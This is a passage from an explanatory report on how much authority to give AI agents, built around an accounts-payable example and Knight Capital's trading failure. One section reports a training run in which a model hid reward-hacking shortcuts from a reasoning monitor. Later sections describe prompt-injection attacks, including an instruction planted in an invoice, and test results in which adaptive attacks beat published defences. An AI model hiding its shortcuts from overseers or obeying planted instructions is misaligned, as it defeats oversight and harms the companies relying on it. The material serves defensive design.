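| Formal proof | The program has a stated property for every possible input, under stated assumptions | Anything that the property or the assumptions leave out |

Tests are the easiest kind of check to obtain and the easiest to overrate. In the missile-defence experiment, all 48 programs passed the same 200 tests, but 21 of them later failed. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million still has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Tests are even weaker if the agent writes them for its own code, because a misunderstanding of the task will appear in both.

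A proof covers every input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. A proof that the payment program never pays the same invoice number twice would not prevent it from paying a supplier twice if the supplier sent the same bill again under a new number. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof that its code meets its specification. That proof depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system.

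These checks also inherit any fault in the specification. Ron and colleagues traced some failures in their experiment to an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Two readings that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers once the program allowed for rounding. The researchers counted a program as wrong if it disagreed with their reference program, which used one of these readings. No automatic check could have established which reading the specification's writers intended.

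Fixed rules should therefore do as much of the checking as they can, and models and people should do the rest. In accounts payable, rules can check sums and currencies and flag repeated invoice numbers. A second model can judge whether a vaguely worded invoice describes the goods on the order, and the manager who placed the order can say whether the company wanted them.

### What an agent's written reasoning shows

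Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is another way to spot errors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, on coding tasks to detect reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at the model's actions and outputs.

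Training can remove mentions of shortcuts from a model's reasoning without removing the shortcuts from its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

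In a comparable run where grading no longer included the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. One small run can't show how often this happens in other models. But even at the start, 11.2% of the shortcuts went unmentioned, and a company that buys a model usually can't tell what pressures training put on the model's reasoning.

Written reasoning is thus better evidence of an error than of its absence. Even after the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is worth having. But an honest mistake may leave no sign in the reasoning, because an agent that misreads an invoice will reason sensibly from the wrong figure. The company has good reason to stop a payment if the accounts-payable agent writes that the amount does not match the order but that it will pay anyway.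 When the agent writes that everything matches, a person or another system still has to compare the invoice with the order.

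## How fast the agent acts and how much it does

A clerk can compare an invoice with an order only if there is time before the payment goes out. Ghanem calls this property of an action time-criticality and defines it as a ratio:

*time-criticality = decision window ÷ time a competent person needs to review the action*

The decision window runs from when the agent proposes an action to when acting would be too late. The undo window starts once the agent has acted. Suppose the accounts-payable agent proposes a payment at 10 a.m., the bank stops accepting payments at 4 p.m., and a clerk needs two minutes to check it. The ratio of the decision window to the review time is 180. If an intruder will finish copying files out of the company's network in 30 seconds, and a security analyst needs five minutes to judge whether the alert is genuine, the ratio is 0.1. A lower ratio means a more urgent action,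 although Ghanem's table confusingly labels urgent actions "high" in time-criticality.

If an action must happen in less than the five minutes an analyst needs to review it, nobody can approve it in time. Hiring more analysts does not help, because each one still needs five minutes. The company can either set limits in advance and let the agent act within them, or not automate the action.

The review time should include the minutes an on-call analyst takes to reach a screen and enough time for a real check. If a clerk clicks "approve" after three seconds, the payment's ratio rises from 180 to 7,200, but the clerk hasn't checked the invoice.

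### When there are too many actions to review

An agent can also take more actions than people can review, even when each action on its own leaves plenty of time for review. If an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and each review takes two minutes, every hour of its work needs 20,000 minutes of review. Keeping up would require about 333 reviewers working without a break.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in accounts payable. One clerk can check 180 payments between 10 a.m. and the 4 p.m. cut-off. If the agent proposes 400 at 10 a.m., the last 220 miss the cut-off. Unlike in the intruder's case, more staff would solve the problem, and so would starting the payment run a day earlier.

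IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The usual alternative is to review a sample. Checking 1% of 10,000 actions an hour takes four reviewers instead of 333. If the agent's error rate jumps to 5%, a random sample of 100 actions will almost certainly include an error. If the rate is 0.1%, the agent makes about ten errors an hour, and in about 90% of hours the sample will contain none of them. Sampling can therefore show that an agent has started to fail badly, but it lets most individual errors through. This makes it suitable for actions whose errors are small or easy to reverse. Fixed rules can send riskier actions, such as first payments to new suppliers, to a person.

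Ghanem argues that auditing a sample of well-limited actions catches more errors than asking people to approve every action, because people stop checking carefully when they have many to approve. Ghanem infers this from research on complacency and did not test the two methods against each other.

### How an action envelope works

With an action envelope, an accountable person makes the decision once, in advance, instead of approving each action. Suppose attackers are trying stolen passwords on the company's customer portal, and an agent can block the network addresses they use. An envelope for it might work like this:

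1. The security director lists the permitted actions. The agent may block a single outside address from the login page, but not the company's own network or its payment provider.
2. The director caps the rate and the total, at 20 new blocks a minute and 200 in force at once.
3. Each block expires after an hour unless an analyst extends it.
4. If the agent reaches a cap, or successful customer logins fall by a tenth, the blocking system refuses new blocks and alerts an analyst. Only the analyst can restart it.
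5. The next day, an analyst reviews a random sample of the blocks and every block that led to a complaint.

The limits keep the damage from a malfunction small and temporary. But one address may serve a whole office or mobile network, so 200 blocks could shut out thousands of customers. The halt condition therefore counts logins as well as blocks. The expiry would not limit the damage if the agent could renew its own blocks every hour.

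Where actions involve money, the envelope needs a cap on value too. The most an agent can lose before someone stops it is

*largest amount per action × actions per hour × hours until the halt.*

An agent allowed to make 60 payments an hour of up to $500 each could misdirect $60,000 in two hours. A daily limit of $10,000 would keep the loss to that amount even if nobody noticed until evening.

Ghanem would let the agent act without approval only within an envelope of actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough to tolerate an error. Disconnecting a live server qualifies if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Actions outside the envelope need approval, and the agent may not take any that are too urgent to wait for it. Ghanem would let only the accountable person widen the envelope, with a record of who did so.

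### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading software has long acted faster than people can approve. On 1 August 2012, a fault in such software cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The program was an order router that followed fixed rules, not an AI agent, but the failure came from acting fast without limits, which is also a danger with AI agents.

The router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The old function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when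 an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the malfunction.

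The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls:

- No adequate check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.
- The main monitoring tool depended on people watching it. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.
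- Staff had no procedure for halting the router or for responding to a serious incident.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. Engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

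A control that rejected child orders once their total exceeded the parent order would probably have stopped the malfunction almost immediately, without human approval.

### What trading rules require

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more detailed requirements for the EU.

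| Stage | US Market Access Rule | EU algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before a trade | Reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits for a customer or the whole firm, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates | Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, disable the system until a designated person re-enables it |
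| During trading | Send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately | Have the trader and an independent risk function monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| At a halt | No separate requirement for a kill switch | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, and to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market |

The US rule also requires brokers to keep the financial controls under their direct and exclusive control, to review them every year and to have the chief executive certify them. These duties were already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied after largely listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked, but nobody had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

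A kill switch would have helped Knight less than order limits, because cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't undo trades already made. A halt can also cause harm, so the EU rules require firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to test the plan every year.

The limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains that when a large order is split into smaller "child" orders, checking only the child orders is not enough, because each can be acceptable while their total is not. ESMA also separates soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which traders may not override or avoid by splitting up the order. An organisation could give an agent both kinds of block, such as an alert at 80%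 of its daily spending limit and a refusal at 100%.

### How regulators apply the rules to AI agents

Regulators have so far mostly applied existing trading rules to AI instead of writing new ones. ESMA notes in a non-binding briefing that the EU's trading rules do not specifically address AI, but it still expects firms to account for AI in their yearly self-assessments. A firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it buys and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If an algorithm chooses the price, timing or quantity of an order, the rules apply even when a trader authorises each order. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and it lists retraining a machine-learning component as a reason to consider new tests.

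The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States, takes a similar position. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes FINRA's rules as technology neutral and creates no new requirements for agents. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where to put human oversight, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them.

Agents that trade for ordinary investors are a harder case, because the customer connects the agent and the broker may know little about it. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that the brokerage Robinhood opened share trading to customers' agents on 27 May 2026, and that Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit them. A month later, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), and five colleagues asked the SEC whether it required limits on funding, positions and order sizes, and whether using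 an outside agent changed the broker's duties.

The wording of the Market Access Rule suggests that a broker giving customers access to an exchange must keep its order limits in place no matter who built the agent. But those limits exist mainly to control the broker's own financial risk. An agent could lose most of a customer's savings through a series of modest trades without exceeding any of the broker's limits, so the customer needs separate limits on the agent.

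### When speed justifies autonomy

The claim that an agent must act alone because people are too slow is convincing only where delay causes harm. An intruder gains from every minute an analyst spends reading, and Ghanem counts this as a reason for more autonomy. A supplier whose invoice is due in 30 days loses nothing if the payment waits until the afternoon. Even if the accounts-payable agent can pay it in a second, the company can queue the day's payments until a clerk has checked them.

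Urgent work often includes a part that can wait. The security agent can block an address for an hour, and an analyst can decide later whether to ban it permanently. Similarly, an agent can search for software flaws at full speed in an isolated copy of a system. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws. Repairs to live systems can go out more slowly, first to a small group of machines, with automatic rollback.

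When an agent really does have to act fast, a person can't approve each action, but software can still enforce a spending cap, because checking it takes a fraction of a second. Knight's customers needed their orders filled promptly, but they didn't need the router to keep buying after it had filled them.

Competition makes the test harder to apply, because a trading firm can truthfully say that pausing may get it a worse price. But other investors bear some of the cost when its orders go wrong. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some investors got worse prices as a result. So a firm's own gain from speed is not enough to justify autonomy. If an action is too urgent for review and an error would be severe and permanent, it is safer not to automate it.

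### Errors that spread between agents

An error can pass through several agents before a person notices it. IMDA describes a common arrangement in which each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Suppose one agent reads 100 invoices a minute and starts recording yen as dollars. A second schedules the payments, and a third forecasts a cash shortage and draws on the company's credit line. The second and third agents correctly process the figures they receive. If a clerk notices after half an hour, the company has up to 3,000 wrong records, and it still owes the loan after correcting them.

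Limits on each agent do not contain this kind of error, because twenty agents that may each spend $10,000 an hour can together spend $200,000. The company also needs a limit on the total, as the Market Access Rule requires for brokers. It can also put checks between the agents, such as holding any batch of payments worth more than twice the usual amount. Information about results also has to get back to the agent that is acting. At Knight, another part of the order system had detected that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

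When the company stops the first agent, it also has to pause any others still working through that agent's output and find every action that relied on the bad figures. It can find those actions only if each record shows where its data came from. The EU rules similarly require trading firms to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order.

When agents belong to different organisations, nobody may be able to stop them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. These failures can happen even if the agents don't communicate. Foster and Sherman point out that trading agents trained on similar data may make the same trades at once and amplify a market shock. This could happen even if every agent stayed inside its own envelope. Exchanges have circuit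 breakers that interrupt trading for everyone, but no central authority could do the same for agents that deal with each other on the open internet.

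## How exposed the agent is to attackers

An agent that deals with outsiders will eventually encounter some who want to misuse it. A misread currency or the fault in Knight's router is an accident, but an attacker searches for the input that causes the most profitable error and then uses it. So an agent that handles ordinary invoices well may still be unsafe with hostile ones.

### How prompt injection works

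Prompt injection means redirecting an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. Suppose a supplier prints an instruction at the bottom of an invoice for any automated reader to add a smiley face to its summary. A clerk would ignore it, but the company's accounts-payable agent might comply. An attacker could use the same method to influence where a payment goes.

The weakness arises because the software around the language model joins the company's instructions, the clerk's request and the text of the invoice into one sequence, and the model responds to the whole sequence. Developers can mark the invoice as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to obey those instructions, but nothing in the software guarantees that it won't.

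The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules. A company that trusts its clerks may have little to fear from jailbreaking, but anyone who can email it an invoice can attempt a prompt injection.

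### The attack surface of a domain

An agent's attack surface is everything an attacker could use to influence the agent or to benefit from that influence. In a given domain, it depends on who can write the content the agent reads, which secrets the agent can access and which channels it can use to send information out.

| Part of the attack surface | In accounts payable | What would enlarge it |
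|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the agent reads | Anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox | Web browsing, or a memory that carries text from one task to the next |
| Which secrets the agent can reach | Suppliers' bank details, negotiated prices and other emails in the mailbox | Access to payroll records or passwords |
| Which channels lead out | Emails to suppliers, and payments with their reference fields | Any tool that can open a web address |

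As Stein explains, an agent with tools for using the open web is more likely to encounter planted instructions, and it can act on them only if it also has tools for taking action.

Companies can easily overlook some of these routes. Text in an internal database still comes from outside if suppliers typed it into a registration form. Willison warns that a tool can leak data just by loading an image or showing the user a link, because the web address can contain the stolen information.

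OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates what an agent can reach from the harm that remains possible after controls take effect. In one example, an agent reads confidential customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it is sent. The approval controls that channel, but the agent has still read the records and might disclose them through another. OpenAI recommends identifying the most consequential effect the agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision.

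### Tests for dangerous combinations

Willison's test looks for a combination of abilities that he calls the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An attacker can steal private data through an agent that can read that data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this attack. Willison cites a flaw in a tool that connected agents to the code-hosting site GitHub. The tool could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes. When researchers report such flaws, vendors usually fix them by blocking the agent's way of sending data out. A user who combines tools from several suppliers can recreate the same danger without any vendor noticing.

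The test covers only the theft of data. An attacker may instead want the agent to delete a file or pay a false invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last item to include changing anything, and the item on private data to include sensitive systems. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the following in one session:

- untrustworthy input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
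- the ability to change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all of them, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

A session lasts until the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session if the change interrupts the attack. For example, an agent could do research on the open web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining that access.

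Passing the test does not make an agent safe. Commenting on the rule, Willison objected that combining untrusted input with the power to change things can do harm even without access to anything sensitive. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' reviews and posts public replies could publish insults in the company's name. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles and warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

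### Which ability to remove in accounts payable

The accounts-payable agent fails both tests. It reads documents from outsiders, has access to bank details and can send emails and money. The company can remove an ability in several ways, each of which leaves the attacker something:

| Ability removed | How the agent would work | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted input | It accepts invoices only from known suppliers through a secure portal | Taking over a supplier's account |
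| Reaching sensitive systems | It copies figures from invoices but cannot open the supplier register, the orders or the payment system | Supplying false figures |
| Changing things and communicating | It matches invoices and recommends payments, while a clerk pays, writes to suppliers and updates bank details | Getting the agent to recommend a false invoice |

Removing the agent's ability to act gives the most safety for the least loss. The agent has to read invoices from outsiders and needs the orders to match them, but it doesn't need to change bank details or send messages to arbitrary recipients. The clerk should check the original invoice and order before paying, because a manipulated agent may also write a false summary.

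The company could keep the payment tool but restrict it. Meta considers an email agent acceptable if it can email only trusted recipients unless it has approval. By the same reasoning, the accounts-payable agent could make payments without approval if the payment system accepted only accounts already in the supplier register and amounts no higher than the order. An attacker might still get a genuine supplier paid too early, but could not send the money to a new account.

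This arrangement works only if the agent cannot also change the bank details in the register.

### Why average error rates mislead

An average error rate describes how an agent performs on the inputs it usually receives. Attackers choose their inputs, and can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

*chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

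At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100.

Real attack attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the expected rates would have been 38% within 10 and 99% within 100. A likely reason for the difference is that nearly every attack failed in some situations, while in others an attack soon succeeded.

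That is little comfort to a company whose agent is in one of the weak situations, because an attacker who finds a working attack can reuse it. Attackers can also spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests, gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the attacker can expect ten successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

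Errors caused by an attacker are also more harmful than ordinary ones, because an attacker will aim for the largest payment the agent can make. Multiplying the usual error rate by the usual loss therefore underestimates the danger. The company should assume that some attacks will succeed and consider the worst possible result.

### Current success rates

The best models have become much harder to manipulate. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark built on public competitions, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and tried them in 37 scenarios covering coding, other tools and control of a computer through its screen. The attacks were meant to cause harm such as leaks of private data or unintended payments.

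| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | – | – | 9.2% |

Attacks on most of the other developers' models succeeded within 15 attempts in 24% to 53% of cases. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

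The result for Fable 5.1 is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the true rate for this set of attacks could easily be twice as high or less than half. The success rate also varies by task. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the agent controlled a computer through its screen, 0.3% of coding cases, and none with other tools. The gap was wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but through a graphical interface they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. A company therefore needs the rate for the kind of environment its own agent will use.

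In OpenAI's tests, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks by a user much better than instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol in August 2026, compared with an average of 3.77% for hidden instructions. The average for hidden instructions was 2.94% against Luna, the most resistant of the three versions. These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because OpenAI used different attacks and environments.

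A low score on a fixed set of attacks can also give false confidence. The Gray Swan attacks were not tailored to the models in the table, whereas a determined attacker can study one agent and adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second*, summarised by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Attacks that adapted over many rounds beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and human participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund beat all 12. These 2025 experiments do not measure today's models, but they show why a defence needs testing by people trying to defeat that particular defence.

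Changing the set of attacks used in a test can change the measured success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. The September system card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, gives 4.8% for the same model.

### Limiting the damage when the model is fooled

Another approach is to assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool the model and to build the agent so that they cannot do much. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the method. If a clerk asked such a system to pay every invoice that matches an order, it could work like this:

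1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, finds the order, compares the amounts and makes the payment.
2. A reading model with no tools extracts the values the program needs, such as an order number and an amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. If an account number comes from an invoice, the software treats it and anything derived from it as untrusted.
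4. Before each action, the software checks the company's rules. It allows a payment to an account from the supplier register, but asks a clerk about an account number that came from an invoice.

A planted instruction cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. Tracking the values fixes a weakness in an earlier design Willison proposed in 2023. That design also separated the two models, but an attacker could still make the reading model return the wrong email address, and the system would then send a document there.

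CaMeL does not detect lies. If an invoice claims $5,000 for goods worth $4,000, the reading model will correctly extract $5,000, and only comparing the invoice with the order will reveal the overcharge. The design stops an outsider from changing what the agent does, but the company still has to check the information the agent relies on.

#### What the separation costs

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, the system will ask for approval so often that people start approving without reading. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this danger.

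Some tasks also do not fit the design. A clerk might ask the agent to do whatever suppliers request in today's emails, but the planning model cannot write the program without knowing what the emails contain. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, a blog post, calls this the "data requires action" failure. It adds that the reading model may lack the context to interpret a document, and that letting it ask the planning model for help could make an attack possible again. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes other designs that also deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks to improve security.

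More security does not always make an agent less useful, however. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences, including CaMeL, on 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment to $1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect a different standing payment to an attacker. Both actions use the same tool, so a defence that controls only which tools the agent may use cannot allow one and block the other.

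Ajar asks each defence about actions that the task does not need, even if the agent never tries them. It then calculates

*over-privilege leakage = harm weights of the unneeded actions allowed ÷ harm weights of all unneeded actions tested.*

The weights range from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects funds or another person. Two of the defences differed by less than 0.009 in leakage, but the one that leaked less had a task completion rate 37 percentage points higher. A poorly designed defence can therefore make a company's agent much less useful without making it any more secure.

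The measure also shows dangers that attack success rates miss. If a model does not follow a planted instruction during a test, the attack fails, even if the defence would have allowed the payment. A later attack that gets the model to follow its instruction would then succeed.

### Do these rules exclude the most useful agents?

Many of the most valuable jobs for an agent involve all the abilities that the tests try to keep apart. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much this restricts agents. Bowley's examples include invoices as private data and supplier documents as untrusted inputs. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will not easily fit its rule, such as background work where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

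The rules restrict combinations of abilities, so a company can often divide the work between an agent and a person. An accounts-payable agent can read and match thousands of invoices alone while a clerk handles the few changes to bank details. The company keeps most of the saving from automation because the dangerous actions are a small part of the job. Dividing the work helps less with a personal assistant that has to read a stranger's email, consult a private calendar and reply within seconds.

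Such rules could become unnecessary if models soon learn to resist attacks well enough. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be compatible with about 2% of situations being vulnerable. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

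Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what a successful attack could do. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeed about 0.07% of the time, so 10,000 hostile emails would produce about seven successes. If each one put an invoice under the wrong budget code, a clerk could correct them all in an afternoon, and the company would lose more than it gained from strict separation. But seven would be far too many if each could reveal the whole supplier register or redirect a month's payments. In that case, the company should deny the agent at least one of the abilities the attack needs.

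## Rules that turn a domain's properties into a level of authority

After a company rates an action's severity, reversibility, verifiability, urgency and exposure to attackers, it still has to turn those ratings into one decision, and the ratings often conflict. For example, a small payment to a known supplier is easy to check but hard to reverse. When an agent matches a vaguely worded invoice to an order, a person can easily correct the match but will find it hard to tell whether it is right. A company can combine the ratings using thresholds, a score, or a comparison of expected losses.

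### What to rate

Some frameworks list the properties without combining them. IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and sorts its factors accordingly:

- **Impact:** how much error the domain tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, how wide a range of actions it can take, and whether someone can reverse them.
- **Likelihood:** the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the whole system, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on an agent that another company built or runs.

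IMDA gives no weights or formula. It also counts autonomy as a cause of risk, so a company must assume a level of autonomy before it can finish the assessment. In practice, the company has to assess the same action at several levels and choose the highest level at which the risk is tolerable.

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, also without a rule for combining them:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example in accounts payable |
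|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of steps and difficulty of the reasoning | A part-delivery billed in two currencies |
| Criticality | Importance of the task and severity of failure | Paying the only supplier of a vital part |
| Uncertainty | Ambiguity about the inputs or the chance of success | An invoice with no order number |
| Duration | Time the task takes | Seconds for a match, weeks for a dispute |
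| Cost | Expense of running the agent | Model fees for reading a long contract |
| Resource requirements | Tools, data, permissions and people the task needs | Access to the bank's payment system |
| Constraints | Operational, legal and ethical limits | A ban on paying sanctioned firms |
| Verifiability | Difficulty and cost of checking the result | Adding up the lines of an invoice |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the effects | Cancelling a queued payment |
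| Contextuality | Amount and sensitivity of background information needed | A supplier's negotiated prices |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference | The tone of a reply to a complaint |

Of the eleven properties, criticality, verifiability and reversibility matter most in deciding whether an agent should act alone. Cost and duration mainly help a company decide whether delegating is worthwhile, and resource requirements determine which permissions the agent needs.

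### Threshold rules

A threshold rule sets conditions that an action has to meet for each level of authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple example in which the agent refers an action to a person if the action's estimated chance of success is too low, if it is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds a spending limit.

Ghanem proposes a fuller rule for software security, based on consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. It sets the highest level of autonomy that an action may have:

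| Highest level | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4: the agent acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Low consequence, fast automatic undo, a good independent check and little exposure to attackers | Removing duplicate security alerts |
| L3: the agent acts within an envelope, and a person can halt it and audits a sample | The action is too urgent for review and has fast undo or a good independent check, or it misses only one condition for L4 | Blocking a network address, with automatic expiry |
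| L2: a person approves each action | High consequence or poor reversibility, with enough time for an informed review | Merging generated code that controls logins |
| L1: the agent advises, and a person decides and acts | No good independent check, and either high consequence or high exposure | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system that attackers may have influenced |

L0, where a person does the work, needs no conditions. A further row reserves certain decisions for people whatever the ratings.

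A better way to undo an action can raise the action's level of authority without any change to the model. For example, disconnecting a live server moves from L2 to L3 once there is a tested way to restore it automatically.

The rule is easy to explain, and a low rating for consequence cannot cancel out a missing check. But its rows overlap. Suppose the accounts-payable agent sends suppliers a standard notice of each payment. Nobody can recall the notice, but it does little harm and software can check its figures. This task meets every condition for L4 except reversibility, which puts it at L3, but poor reversibility also puts it at L2. Ghanem does not specify which row takes precedence.

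The L3 row also permits more than Ghanem seems to intend. Read literally, it would let an agent take an urgent, severe and irreversible action as long as a good independent check existed, but Ghanem defines L3 as covering only reversible actions with bounded consequences. A company adopting the table should require L3 actions to be reversible and limited in the damage they can do, and use the lower level whenever two rows apply.

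Ghanem leaves the accountable person in each organisation to decide what counts as "high" and "low", and acknowledges that this makes results hard to compare between organisations. Two companies can follow the same table and give their agents very different authority if one counts any loss above $1,000 as high and the other counts only losses above $100,000.

#### How Dayos sorted its tickets

Dayos used a similar procedure to divide IT tickets into automated (60%), approved (30%) and human-only (10%) tiers. By its own account in IMDA's framework, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Errors in the automated tier are minor and fully reversible, those in the approved tier are moderately severe and partly reversible, and those in the human-only tier are severe and reversible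 only to a limited extent.

The account omits the scores and the cut-offs, so another company could not reproduce the tiers. Dayos also sells the platform that its agent runs on, which gives it a reason to present the results favorably.

The controls Dayos describes for automated tickets look weak for access requests. The agent proposes a solution, the user who filed the ticket confirms it, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly. This works for a password reset, because users know whether they can log in. But an employee who receives too much access has little reason to object, and could copy confidential files before the audit. Dayos describes every action in this tier as reversible, but withdrawing the employee's access would not undo the copying.

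### Scores

A score turns the ratings into numbers and combines them. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for agents in financial institutions:

*score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools*

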